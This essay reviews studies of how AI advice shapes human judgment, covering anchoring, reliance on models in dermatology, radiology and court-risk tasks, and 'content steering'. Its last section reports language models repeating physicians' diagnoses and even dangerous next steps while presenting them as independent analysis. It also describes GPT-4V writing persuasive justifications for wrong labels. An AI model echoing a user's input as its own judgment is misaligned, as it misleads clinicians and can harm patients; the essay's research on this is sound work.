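All three exponents are 1 for a rational judge. Anchoring means that β is above 1, so the judge gives the AI's prediction too much weight. A higher β makes people agree with the AI more often, so the researchers measured anchoring by the rate of agreement.

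In one experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases to match that figure. On the 36 test cases, the AI was right only 58.3% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its correct predictions. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case. On the reversed cases, they disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The researchers concluded that more time reduces anchoring.

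Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that these participants had good reason to follow the AI, since the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate and had shown them practice cases consistent with that figure. The researchers' own formula supports this objection. An AI that is right 60% of the time should multiply the odds of its answer by 1.5 (60/40), and one that is right 85% of the time should multiply them by 5.7 (85/15). A participant who knew that the AI was 60% accurate would need a β of about 4.3 to be moved as much as an unbiased participant who believed it was 85% accurate. Both would agree with the AI equally often, so we can't tell from the rate of agreement whether participants were anchored or trusted the researchers.

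By this reasoning, the participants may have followed the AI too little. Before the eight predictions were reversed, the AI had given them probabilities of 60% to 80%. Someone who could predict from the student's data about as well as the AI would have been at most 80% sure of the right answer, which is not enough to overrule advice that seems 85% accurate. Yet participants overruled it in about half to two thirds of these cases. Perhaps they doubted the 85% figure, or found some cases clearer than the AI's probabilities suggested.

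The effect of time is also weak evidence of anchoring. Collins points out that disagreement looks the same whether people gradually adjust away from an anchor or defer to the AI until they find a clear reason not to, which they are more likely to find with more time. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) ran four studies with 898 people and could not confirm that having less time draws estimates closer to an anchor. Anchoring itself disappeared in the two studies that used a visual scale or a choice between two answers. Rastogi and colleagues' pass-or-fail task also offered only two answers.

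Their second experiment had 479 participants and a comparison group that never saw the AI's predictions. The AI had only seven of the ten facts, so participants had information that it lacked. It was about 60% accurate, though participants were again told it was 85% accurate. Some groups had extra time on cases where the AI had low confidence, and one of these groups also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

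| Group | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy where the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Rastogi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy in the last column to anchoring. But anyone who gives advice any weight will do worse on the cases where it is wrong, and people can't know in advance which cases those are. Collins argues that participants could have avoided this loss only by ignoring the AI altogether. They would then have lost what they gained when it was right, which was enough to leave every group's overall accuracy at 61% or 62%. The experiment shows that people failed to combine their extra facts with the AI's prediction in a way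 that beat either alone, but it doesn't show that anchoring was the reason.

The original interpretation has nevertheless spread. The review *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) treats two claims as established: that anchoring harms human-AI teams when the AI is wrong, and that more time reduces anchoring.

Collins argues that people usually adjust too far away from AI advice. He cites a review of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This supports his claim less than he suggests, because a team can also fall short when the person is the better of the two and follows the AI too often. More directly, he uses data from Dietvorst and colleagues to show that people who chose to use a statistical model, and could then change ten of its forecasts, made the forecasts less accurate.

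### Advice that judges know is useless

A cleaner test of anchoring uses worthless advice, because people should give it no weight and any systematic movement towards it is a distortion. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Collins recounts that those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

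*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) applied the idea of anchoring to the judge-advisor experiment. Across four experiments, judges moved their estimates towards advice that the researchers had described as useless. This shift remained after the researchers accounted for any deliberate use of the advice, so it did not come only from some judges choosing to give the advice a little weight. The anchoring effect also didn't depend on the quality of the advice.

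In an earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (2010), Schultze found that judges could not fully discount numbers that supposedly came from a random generator. He suggests that judges may believe the numbers have some validity after all, or that they may consider whether a number could be right and, in doing so, recall facts that fit it. Someone shown 1,400 km as the distance between two cities might remember how long the flight takes but not how close the cities look on a map. The final estimate then feels like the judge's own because it uses facts the judge knows.

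An anchor that pulls equally hard toward good and bad advice won't always do harm. Suppose it adds 0.1 to whatever weight a judge deliberately gives the advice. If the advice is useless and the judge gives it no weight, the total is 0.1 when it should be zero. But if the advice deserves 0.5 and the judge gives it only 0.3, the anchor brings the total to 0.4 and makes the answer more accurate.

It is unclear how strongly an AI's answer anchors an ordinary user. Some other effects of irrelevant numbers have not replicated in larger samples, including one mentioned in *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The experiments on useless advice make it plausible that an AI's answer anchors people, but they don't show how much of people's movement towards a competent model's answer is due to anchoring.

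### Comparing people with a benchmark

When advice has some value, researchers need to work out how much people should change their judgments in response before they can say whether people changed them too much. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tried to do this with 377 people in the United States, who each looked at 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then revise their estimate.

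The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Participants were right 61.8% of the time before its advice and 66.2% after it, counting a probability above 50% as "over 21". They left their answer unchanged in 78.6% of cases. If they had always deferred to the AI, their accuracy would have risen more than three times as much.

Kovach and colleagues fitted a formula like Rastogi and colleagues', in which an exponent of 1 means the correct weight. The exponent was 0.51 for the advice and 0.78 for the participants' own first answers. They call this underweighting of advice automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. All participants answered before seeing the advice, so commitment to their first answers may explain part of the neglect.

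However, the average obscures two different mistakes: people moved too little when they were unsure, and apparently too much when they were sure and the AI contradicted them. The AI recommended "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under, so this advice should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 2.75. A participant who starts at 45% should therefore rise to 69%, but those who started between 40% and 50% rose by only about 8 points. Participants who started at 10% or below had an average first answer of 2.5%, which should have risen to about 7% but rose to 32%.

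That large movement may be more sensible than it looks. The benchmark takes the first answer at face value, but people who are right only 61.8% of the time are probably overconfident when they report 2.5%. When the AI contradicts them, they get new evidence and could also reasonably doubt their first answer.

The benchmark also assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's, although both judged the same photograph. If a beard makes a teenager look 25 to both of them, the AI's agreement adds little evidence. If their errors were unrelated, they would have agreed on about 56% of the photographs. They agreed on 62.5%, so they probably shared some errors and the advice deserved somewhat less weight. Kovach and colleagues point out that a full calculation would require knowing how often the AI gives each recommendation for faces that look the same to the participant. They told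 half the participants the AI's overall accuracy, but not these frequencies, and the two halves revised their answers in much the same way.

### A criterion for distortion

Advice distorts a judgment if the judge changes their answer more than the advice's accuracy warrants, or if they then count the new answer as evidence independent of the advice.

How far advice should move a judge's answer depends on how accurate the judge and the advisor actually are and how much their errors overlap, not on how accurate the judge believes the advice to be. A judge who reasons perfectly can still end up with a distorted answer if someone has overstated the advisor's accuracy. Giving the judge the true accuracy figure would then help more than allowing extra time or changing when they see the advice. If people move towards advice they know is worthless, a better figure won't help, but hiding the advice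 until they have answered might.

Counting a judge's answer as evidence separate from the advice behind it can do harm even when the judge gave that advice exactly the right weight. Suppose a doctor has no opinion about a scan, and half of patients with such scans have a tumour. A model that is right 80% of the time reports a tumour. The doctor adopts its answer and should be 80% sure. But if the doctor then treats the two matching answers as independent opinions, each 80% reliable, the probability seems to rise to 94%. The diagnosis is the same, but the doctor may now skip a biopsy that an 80% probability would have justified.

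Weight of advice can't detect this mistake because it measures only how far the answer moved, so researchers also have to ask judges how confident they are. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, treat changing one's confidence as a way of using advice separate from changing one's estimate. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, make a similar distinction and examine how advice can make overconfidence worse. An improved estimate can justify some extra confidence, but its agreement with the advice doesn't add to that justification, because the advice produced the estimate.

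## How seeing AI advice changes human judgment

Researchers test whether seeing an AI's answer first changes people's judgment by randomly assigning some people to answer before they see it and others to answer afterwards. If seeing it first makes people more likely to adopt the AI's answer, those who answer afterwards should make more of the AI's mistakes.

### Diagnosing skin conditions before or after the AI

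Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran two experiments of this kind. In the first, 623 people without medical training each judged whether each of 12 photographed moles was a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless nevus. In the second, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in their three most likely diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions. The AI was right on exactly 10 of the 12 moles and on an average of 9.5 of the 12 conditions.

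Everyone made two decisions about each photograph. The human-first groups answered alone, then saw the AI's output and answered again. The AI-first groups saw the photograph and the output together and answered, then reconsidered after the output disappeared.

Once both groups had seen the AI's output, order made almost no difference to lay people's accuracy. The human-first group was 0.5 percentage points ahead, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.6. Among physicians, the human-first group was 2 percentage points behind, but the interval ran from −9.1 to 5.0, so order may have had a sizeable effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

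Equal averages can hide opposite effects. The AI was right on five moles for every one it got wrong, so if seeing its answer first lowered people's accuracy by 5 points on the moles it got wrong and raised it by 1 point on the rest, their average would not change. Xu and colleagues write that the AI-first groups had worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. As evidence, they compare the share of participants in each group who were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on photographs that the AI also got right. This share was 8.4 points higher in the AI-first group among lay people and 19 points higher among physicians who read explanations from a language model. Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other factors.

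This measure also counts people who never followed the AI, because anyone who missed every photograph the AI got wrong is "deferential," even if their wrong answers differed from the AI's. Without help, physicians put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would still miss two such photographs 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885). In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about the study's August 2026 publication in *Nature Medicine*, Xu says that language-model explanations produced particularly strong deference in physicians who saw them first. These figures are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true.

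### Wrong advice after a good first judgment

Answering first did not protect lay people from the AI's mistakes. In the human-first group, accuracy on moles the AI got wrong fell by 14.6 to 21.1 points after people saw its output, depending on the type of explanation.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found much the same with simulated trials. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The researchers made up the AI's assessments so that the first two agreed with the witnesses and the third contradicted them. One group judged each case alone and then confirmed or changed the AI's assessment. The other group did these steps in the opposite order.

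On the third case, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong assessment were accurate, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. When the first group then saw the assessment, its accuracy fell to 43.2%. The group that saw the AI first scored 34.2% at the same step, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. But with only 150 participants, a real advantage of 9 points would be hard to detect.

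Only 25 of these 150 people accepted the AI's wrong assessment, and 58 gave the answer that the witness statements supported. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option. The scoring counts this as an error, but it is a fairly natural response when the AI's assessment is the opposite of what the witnesses say.

In a second experiment, 260 people rated guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average rating was 18.1 among people who judged alone and 28.2 among people who had seen the AI's assessment. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. The AI was right in six of the nine cases, so if its errors are unrelated to the person's, its assessment should double the odds of the verdict it favours. Doubling the odds of guilt raises 18.1% to 31%, and halving them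 lowers 79.8% to 66%. People moved slightly less than that in both directions. Agudo and colleagues describe a possible anchoring effect, but participants who knew the AI's accuracy and reasoned correctly would have moved at least as far.

However, participants didn't know how accurate the AI was, and their ratings barely changed when it was right. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, ratings were 16.9 with the AI and 18.9 without it. When they pointed to guilt, ratings were 81.3 with the AI and 77.8 without it. Neither difference was significant. The AI's wrong advice therefore harmed judgments more than its correct advice improved them, partly because the researchers had chosen cases that people could easily judge alone.

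Other experiments show a benefit from judging first. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen, in which people estimated how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. They were most accurate when they made their own estimate first and revised it after seeing the algorithm's. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish, and those who answered before seeing the AI's answer did better when the AI was wrong. Judging first may help in some tasks, but it doesn't reliably stop people from abandoning a right answer.

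### What a fluent explanation adds

Xu and colleagues also varied how the AI supported its diagnosis. Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the model, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that processes both images and text. The table shows the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, between their first and second answers.

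| What people saw with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | All moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons made the AI more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. They gave the best overall results because the AI was right on 83% of the moles. If people responded the same way to a model that was right less than about 61% of the time, its written advice would make their judgments worse.

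In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that a wrong model hurts people more than a right one helps them. This can be true even if people don't follow wrong advice more readily. Lay people were right about 70% of the time on their own, so right advice could correct at most 30 points of error, while wrong advice could remove up to 70 points of accuracy. If their unaided accuracy was the same for moles with right advice and moles with wrong advice, written reasons led them to correct about 45% of their errors (13.4/30) and give up about 30% of their right answers (21.1/70). They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough for the gains to match the losses.

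The way the researchers produced the reasons helps explain why. A separate image classifier made the diagnosis, and the researchers then gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis and told it to justify the diagnosis. It would have argued for either melanoma or nevus, depending on the label. In one example, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match. That was a fair description, and asymmetry is on the standard checklist for melanoma, so a lay reader had little reason to object.

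Dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, written reasons had a more noticeable advantage over heat maps and similar images among explanations that the dermatologists had rated poorly. People were evidently responding to something other than the quality of the reasons. Xu and colleagues suggest that people responded to how much easier it is to read a complete story than to interpret a heat map. They also acknowledge that their instructions may have made GPT-4V sound more confident. The results come from a 2024 model with one set of instructions, and a model that pointed out the evidence against its own diagnosis might affect people differently.

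### Does expertise protect people?

Xu and colleagues found that physicians, unlike lay people, lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong. According to Zewe, Xu says this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while beginners use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

But the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Before seeing the AI's advice, they ranked the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, compared with about 70% accuracy for lay people on their easier task. A physician who replaces a wrong diagnosis of eczema with the AI's wrong diagnosis of Lyme disease has followed bad advice, but their accuracy score stays at zero. To show that physicians resisted bad advice, the researchers would need to count how often they adopted the AI's specific wrong diagnosis.

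A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative because they had the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Written reasons also affected physicians and lay people differently. They raised physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, the least of any format. The bare diagnosis raised it by 25.8 points, but this difference could easily be chance. Physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely when they read written reasons, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the AI. Among lay people, written reasons weakened this link when the AI was wrong.

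An earlier study of breast cancer screening shows more clearly how much expertise helps, because its radiologists were good at the task. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to standard categories of suspicion after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
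|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the right answer. They were still wrong in more than half of those cases, so a hospital can't assume that an expert who reads the AI's answer first will catch its mistakes.

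Xu and colleagues also found that lay people they classed as deferential had been less accurate to begin with, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the others. This partly follows from the definition, since less accurate people are more likely to miss the moles that the AI gets wrong. Deferring could also be sensible for them, because someone who is right 66% of the time has more to gain from an AI that is right 83% of the time, and is less able to notice when it is wrong.

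### Influence that people don't notice

People seem to be poor judges of how much an AI has influenced them, as the students in Koehler and Beauregard's study were with human advice. This would make it hard for them to correct for the influence.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, looked for unnoticed influence in online shopping, where Amazon shows an AI-generated summary of customer reviews. They asked 278 people in the United States to consider buying four products for a friend (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags). Participants read the seller's description of each product and rated it on a five-point scale. They then saw either an AI summary or four customer reviews, rated the product again, saw the other source and rated it a final time. The researchers rewrote real summaries into positive and negative versions that covered the same features,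 so the camera's autofocus was described as either fast or slow.

People's attitudes moved about 0.89 points in the direction of the AI summary's verdict when they saw the summary before the reviews, and about 0.39 points when they saw it afterwards. The reviews had about the same effect whether people read them first or second. Negative summaries had much more effect than positive ones, perhaps because the seller's description had already given people a favourable impression. In the researchers' model, a negative summary shown first lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by 0.3.

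Participants consistently rated the customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summaries, even though the summaries sometimes changed their ratings more. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that people underestimate how much they rely on the summaries. This evidence is indirect, because helpfulness ratings don't measure influence. A shopper rating a camera might change the rating after reading a summary and still find the reviews more helpful because they explain what went wrong with it.

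The order effect may also be reasonable. The study measured how far each source moved people when they saw it, and a summary should move them less if they have just read reviews that say the same thing. But this doesn't explain why the reviews kept their full influence when they came second. When the two sources conflicted, people left their attitude unchanged 46% of the time after the AI summary, but only 23% of the time after the reviews. Detailed stories from named or numbered customers may be harder to dismiss than a paragraph that begins "Customers say", but shoppers who read only the summary won't see those stories.

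### Holding on to the first answer

AI advice can influence people strongly without making them more accurate. An early pair of experiments used COMPAS, software that many US state courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In one experiment, people rated the risk posed by 40 real defendants after seeing altered scores. Those who saw scores three points below the real ones gave an average rating of 3.9 out of 10, and those who saw scores three points above gave 6.0. In the other, people who saw the real scores predicted reoffending no more accurately than people who saw no scores (51.0% correct versus 54.2%), although the software itself was correct about 65% of the time.

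People who answer before seeing an AI's advice often change their answers too little. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction and its 68% accuracy rate. Participants changed their own predictions in only a minority of cases.

Participants in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) were more willing to change their decisions. In the experiment, 400 employees in South Korea divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on how their portfolio performed in a simulation. Each participant then saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise the portfolio. GPT-4 Turbo's recommendation put 30% in one of the riskiest products, while GPT-4o's spread most of the money across safer ones.

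Most participants (81%) changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, by about half of the suggested adjustment. Because the researchers assigned the recommendations at random, they could also measure how much of the difference between recommendations carried over into people's choices. They found that 37% did, which is close to the average weight of 0.39 that people give to human advice. A short written rationale had no detectable effect, unlike the written reasons in the skin experiment.

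Going half way toward the AI's advice seems sensible, since investors can reasonably differ about risk and neither recommendation was the right answer. Two leading models of the time gave very different advice from the same product table. Even the same model varied, with GPT-4o producing the portfolio that participants saw in only 16 of 100 attempts.

Some participants overrated their own choices. After revising their portfolios, 27% said that their original had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, which was true for only 3%. These people changed their portfolios as much as others did, but less of the change was toward the AI's recommendation. Because they were asked after the revision, their belief may have been a justification for ignoring the advice rather than the cause. Everyone also chose a portfolio before seeing the recommendation, so the experiment can't show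 whether committing to a choice made people resist the advice.

The best-known evidence that experts underuse AI comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI less weight than its accuracy justified. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists could overcome these mistakes, it would usually be better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

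Later work has found similar underweighting outside medicine, including Kovach and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces. According to Choi and colleagues, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) found that when people combine their own forecast with an algorithm's, they adjust the weight on each forecast only slightly for how informative it is.

### Why people rely on AI both too much and too little

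Giving all advice about the same weight is enough to make people underuse good advice and overuse bad advice. Suppose people move 40% of the way towards any advice. That is too little if the advisor is much better than they are and the right weight is 80%, and too much if the advisor is poor and the right weight is 10%. An experimenter who tests people with an excellent model will report that they neglect AI, and one who deliberately shows them wrong advice will report that they trust it too much, though people may have behaved identically in both experiments.

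The two mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues describe can push the same radiologist in opposite directions. Suppose a tumour was as likely as not before the scan, and the radiologist's reading puts the chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI's reading gives the same odds, but its errors and the radiologist's have a correlation of 0.6. If the errors are bell-shaped, the correct way to combine the readings is to add the logarithms of the two odds and divide the sum by one plus the correlation, or 1.6. The radiologist instead gives full weight to their own reading and half weight to the AI's, and ignores the correlation.

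| | Correct probability of a tumour | Radiologist's probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI also favours a tumour at 80% | 85% | 89% |
| AI favours no tumour at 80% | 50% | 67% |

The radiologist is overconfident when the AI agrees and doesn't change their mind enough when it disagrees. Giving the AI more weight would fix the second mistake but worsen the overconfidence, unless the radiologist also gave their own reading less weight.

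When people see AI advice, and whether it comes with an explanation, can change how much they rely on it without making them better at spotting its errors. Someone who has already written down a diagnosis may give all later advice less weight, which helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right. In the skin experiment, written explanations led lay people to give the advice more weight, whether it was right or wrong.

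Expertise can help people judge which advice to follow. In the mammography study, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than beginners and were just as accurate when the suggestions were right. But people can also be selective for bad reasons. Agudo and colleagues describe another experiment by Green and Chen, in which people were more likely to follow an algorithm when it predicted a high risk of reoffending for Black defendants or a low risk for white defendants.

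## How seeing a human's answer changes what the model advises

A person also influences the model by putting an opinion in the prompt. People do this to human advisors too. In an example from the newsletter OBHDP (2024), a manager asks a colleague how long a project will take and adds, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" The colleague now has the manager's estimate in mind and may give one close to it.

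Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) found in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* that people include an anchor like this in 20% to 50% of their requests for numerical advice. One of their samples came from a personal finance forum on Reddit. According to RealKM's *How to avoid anchors and get truly independent advice*, 30% to 40% of more than 800 posts contained the writer's own view, as in "Are four credit cards too many?"

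In five experiments with 6,981 people, participants asking for advice were more likely to include an anchor, such as their own guess, when they wanted to seem capable and hard-working, and less likely when they wanted to avoid influencing the advisor. Anchors made a better impression but made the final decision less accurate. In one experiment that RealKM describes, people estimated a building's height with the help of six advisors, whose answers were too similar when the request included a guess.

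Advisors who move towards the judge's estimate can make the combined answer much less accurate. Suppose the judge and six advisors make estimates with unrelated errors, each with a standard deviation of 10. The average of all seven has a standard deviation of 3.8. If each advisor first moves halfway towards the judge's estimate, that estimate makes up four sevenths of the average, and the standard deviation rises to 6.0. The average of all seven is then less accurate than the average of three estimates made independently.

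*What's accessible is expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports two further experiments with 2,109 people, in which those who had engaged more deeply with a decision were more likely to anchor their advisor because their own view was fresh in their minds. In a talk on this research, *Including anchors when seeking advice*, Larrick (2026) likewise named effortful thinking and the wish to make a good impression as the two main reasons people do this. Few people need to impress a chatbot, but someone who has just worked out an answer may still type it into the prompt. Having people form their own answer before they consult the model therefore protects their judgment from its influence, but can also lead them to bias its advice.

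### Doctors who gave the model their diagnoses

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in training. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps, such as tests. Other physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group they came from.

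The researchers customised a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions. An earlier trial had found that ordinary access to a language model didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the model did very well alone. The researchers hoped that a more structured exchange would help. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted in the case and saw the model's analysis before answering. The 43 in the human-first group answered using ordinary medical references, then pasted in the case with their answers, which they could revise afterwards. The model could compare its diagnoses with the physician's and criticise both.

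| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Human-first physicians, after seeing the model's analysis | 82% |
| AI-first physicians | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The score without AI comes from the human-first group's first answers. Both groups scored significantly higher with the model's help. The 3-point difference between the groups could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

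Human-first physicians may have done worse on those parts because they held on to their first answers. After they saw the model's analysis, their scores on those parts rose in 52 cases, fell in 12, and stayed the same in 83. But they may also have received less useful advice. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's input, but the person running the sessions noticed that its analyses seemed to follow that input.

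To check whether having physicians' answers in the prompt changed the model's analyses, Everett and colleagues compared 29 sets of first answers from the human-first group with two sets of analyses. The model wrote one set with physicians' answers in the prompt and the other, for the same cases in the AI-first group, without them. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in 48% of the analyses written with physicians' answers (14 of 29) and 3% of those written without them (1 of 29). Next steps overlapped completely in 52% and 24%, respectively.

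The instruction probably failed because a language model processes the whole prompt before it produces its first word. Telling the model to analyse the case first can change the order of its answer, but it still generates the analysis from text that includes the physician's list.

The sample is small, with 58 analyses covering only two of the six cases, and the researchers chose to examine it after noticing the pattern. GPT-4o decided whether two diagnoses matched. The measure counts only complete overlap, so it misses an analysis that went from sharing none of the physician's diagnoses to sharing two. It also doesn't account for whether the shared diagnoses were right. The result is good evidence that the model's analyses weren't independent, but it can't show that they were worse.

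*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found an effect in the same direction in a larger test with the same material. For each of 67 sets of physicians' answers, GPT-4o was given the trial's cases 20 times with the answers and 20 times without them. When the model saw the physician's answers, the share of runs in which it listed at least three of the physician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. For next steps, the share rose from 12.6% to 75.2%.

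In the trial, 97% of the human-first group agreed that the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. Some of that confidence presumably came from seeing their own diagnoses again, but the survey can't show how much, because 96% of the AI-first group also agreed.

### How to measure content steering

Lopez and colleagues use the term content steering for a model's tendency to repeat more of what a person supplied than it would have said alone, while presenting it as its own analysis. They measure it by asking the model for diagnoses first without the physician's list and then with it. Suppose a physician lists five diagnoses. If the model names two of them on its own and four after seeing the list, the overlap rises from 40% to 80%, and the steering is 40 percentage points. The researchers subtract the initial overlap because a competent model and physician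 would agree on some diagnoses anyway.

Their main experiment used 61 case reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026. Each report describes a patient and then presents a discussion in which experts eventually reach the diagnosis. The researchers cut each report off before the discussion and used the experts' diagnoses and next steps as the physician's input. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. They ran each case 20 times under each condition, and again instructed the models to work independently and not to mimic the physician.

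The models listed at least three of the experts' diagnoses in 65.8% of runs without the experts' input and in 93.5% with it. For next steps, the share of runs rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The average share of the experts' diagnoses that a model listed rose by 10.6 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on its low reasoning setting and by 48.5 for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that answers without extended reasoning.

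The researchers also tested what happens when the physician has missed the diagnosis. In this condition, which they call adversarial, they deleted the right diagnosis from the experts' list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. On average across the 21 configurations, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone. The drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations.

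| Model | Change in how often it listed the right diagnosis, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| Qwen3, without extended reasoning | −11.7 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 |
| Qwen3, with extended reasoning | −3.9 |
| GPT-5, higher reasoning settings | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all settings | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, both settings | −0.7 to +0.2 |

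More reasoning made GPT-5 and Qwen3 less dependent on the physician's list, but it had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newest models in the experiment were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all from 2025. Since GPT-4o lost 30 points and Gemini 3 Pro almost none, a hospital shouldn't assume that any of these figures applies to a later model.

These drops may also understate the problem. The researchers removed the right diagnosis without putting a wrong one in its place, so the physician's list still contained only diagnoses that experts had considered plausible. The models could give up to seven diagnoses, so they could have repeated the physician's whole list and still added the missing one. A physician convinced of one wrong diagnosis might well mislead a model more.

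The models repeated the wrong next steps more often than the wrong lists. Clinicians rated how much each step could harm a patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11%. Counting a step that appears in just one of 20 runs is a strict standard, but a doctor usually runs a model only once and can't tell whether a dangerous suggestion is a rare error.

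### Better reasoning or repetition?

When the experts' list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they did alone. The gain ranged from 9.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting to 44.2 for Qwen3 without extended reasoning, and it was significant in every configuration. The average gain was almost four times the average loss, which might suggest that physicians' input does far more good than harm.

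However, a model could achieve this gain without any medical knowledge by copying the experts' whole list, which always included the right diagnosis. The experts' next steps gave further clues because they included the tests that had confirmed the diagnosis, and a request for a test that detects only one disease more or less identifies that disease.

The models may also have reasoned better. An expert's list can include a disease the model would have overlooked, which the model can then compare with the patient's symptoms. All 21 configurations ranked the right diagnosis first more often after seeing the experts' input. Copying a list doesn't by itself establish which diagnosis belongs first, although the confirming tests might. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish better reasoning from copying.

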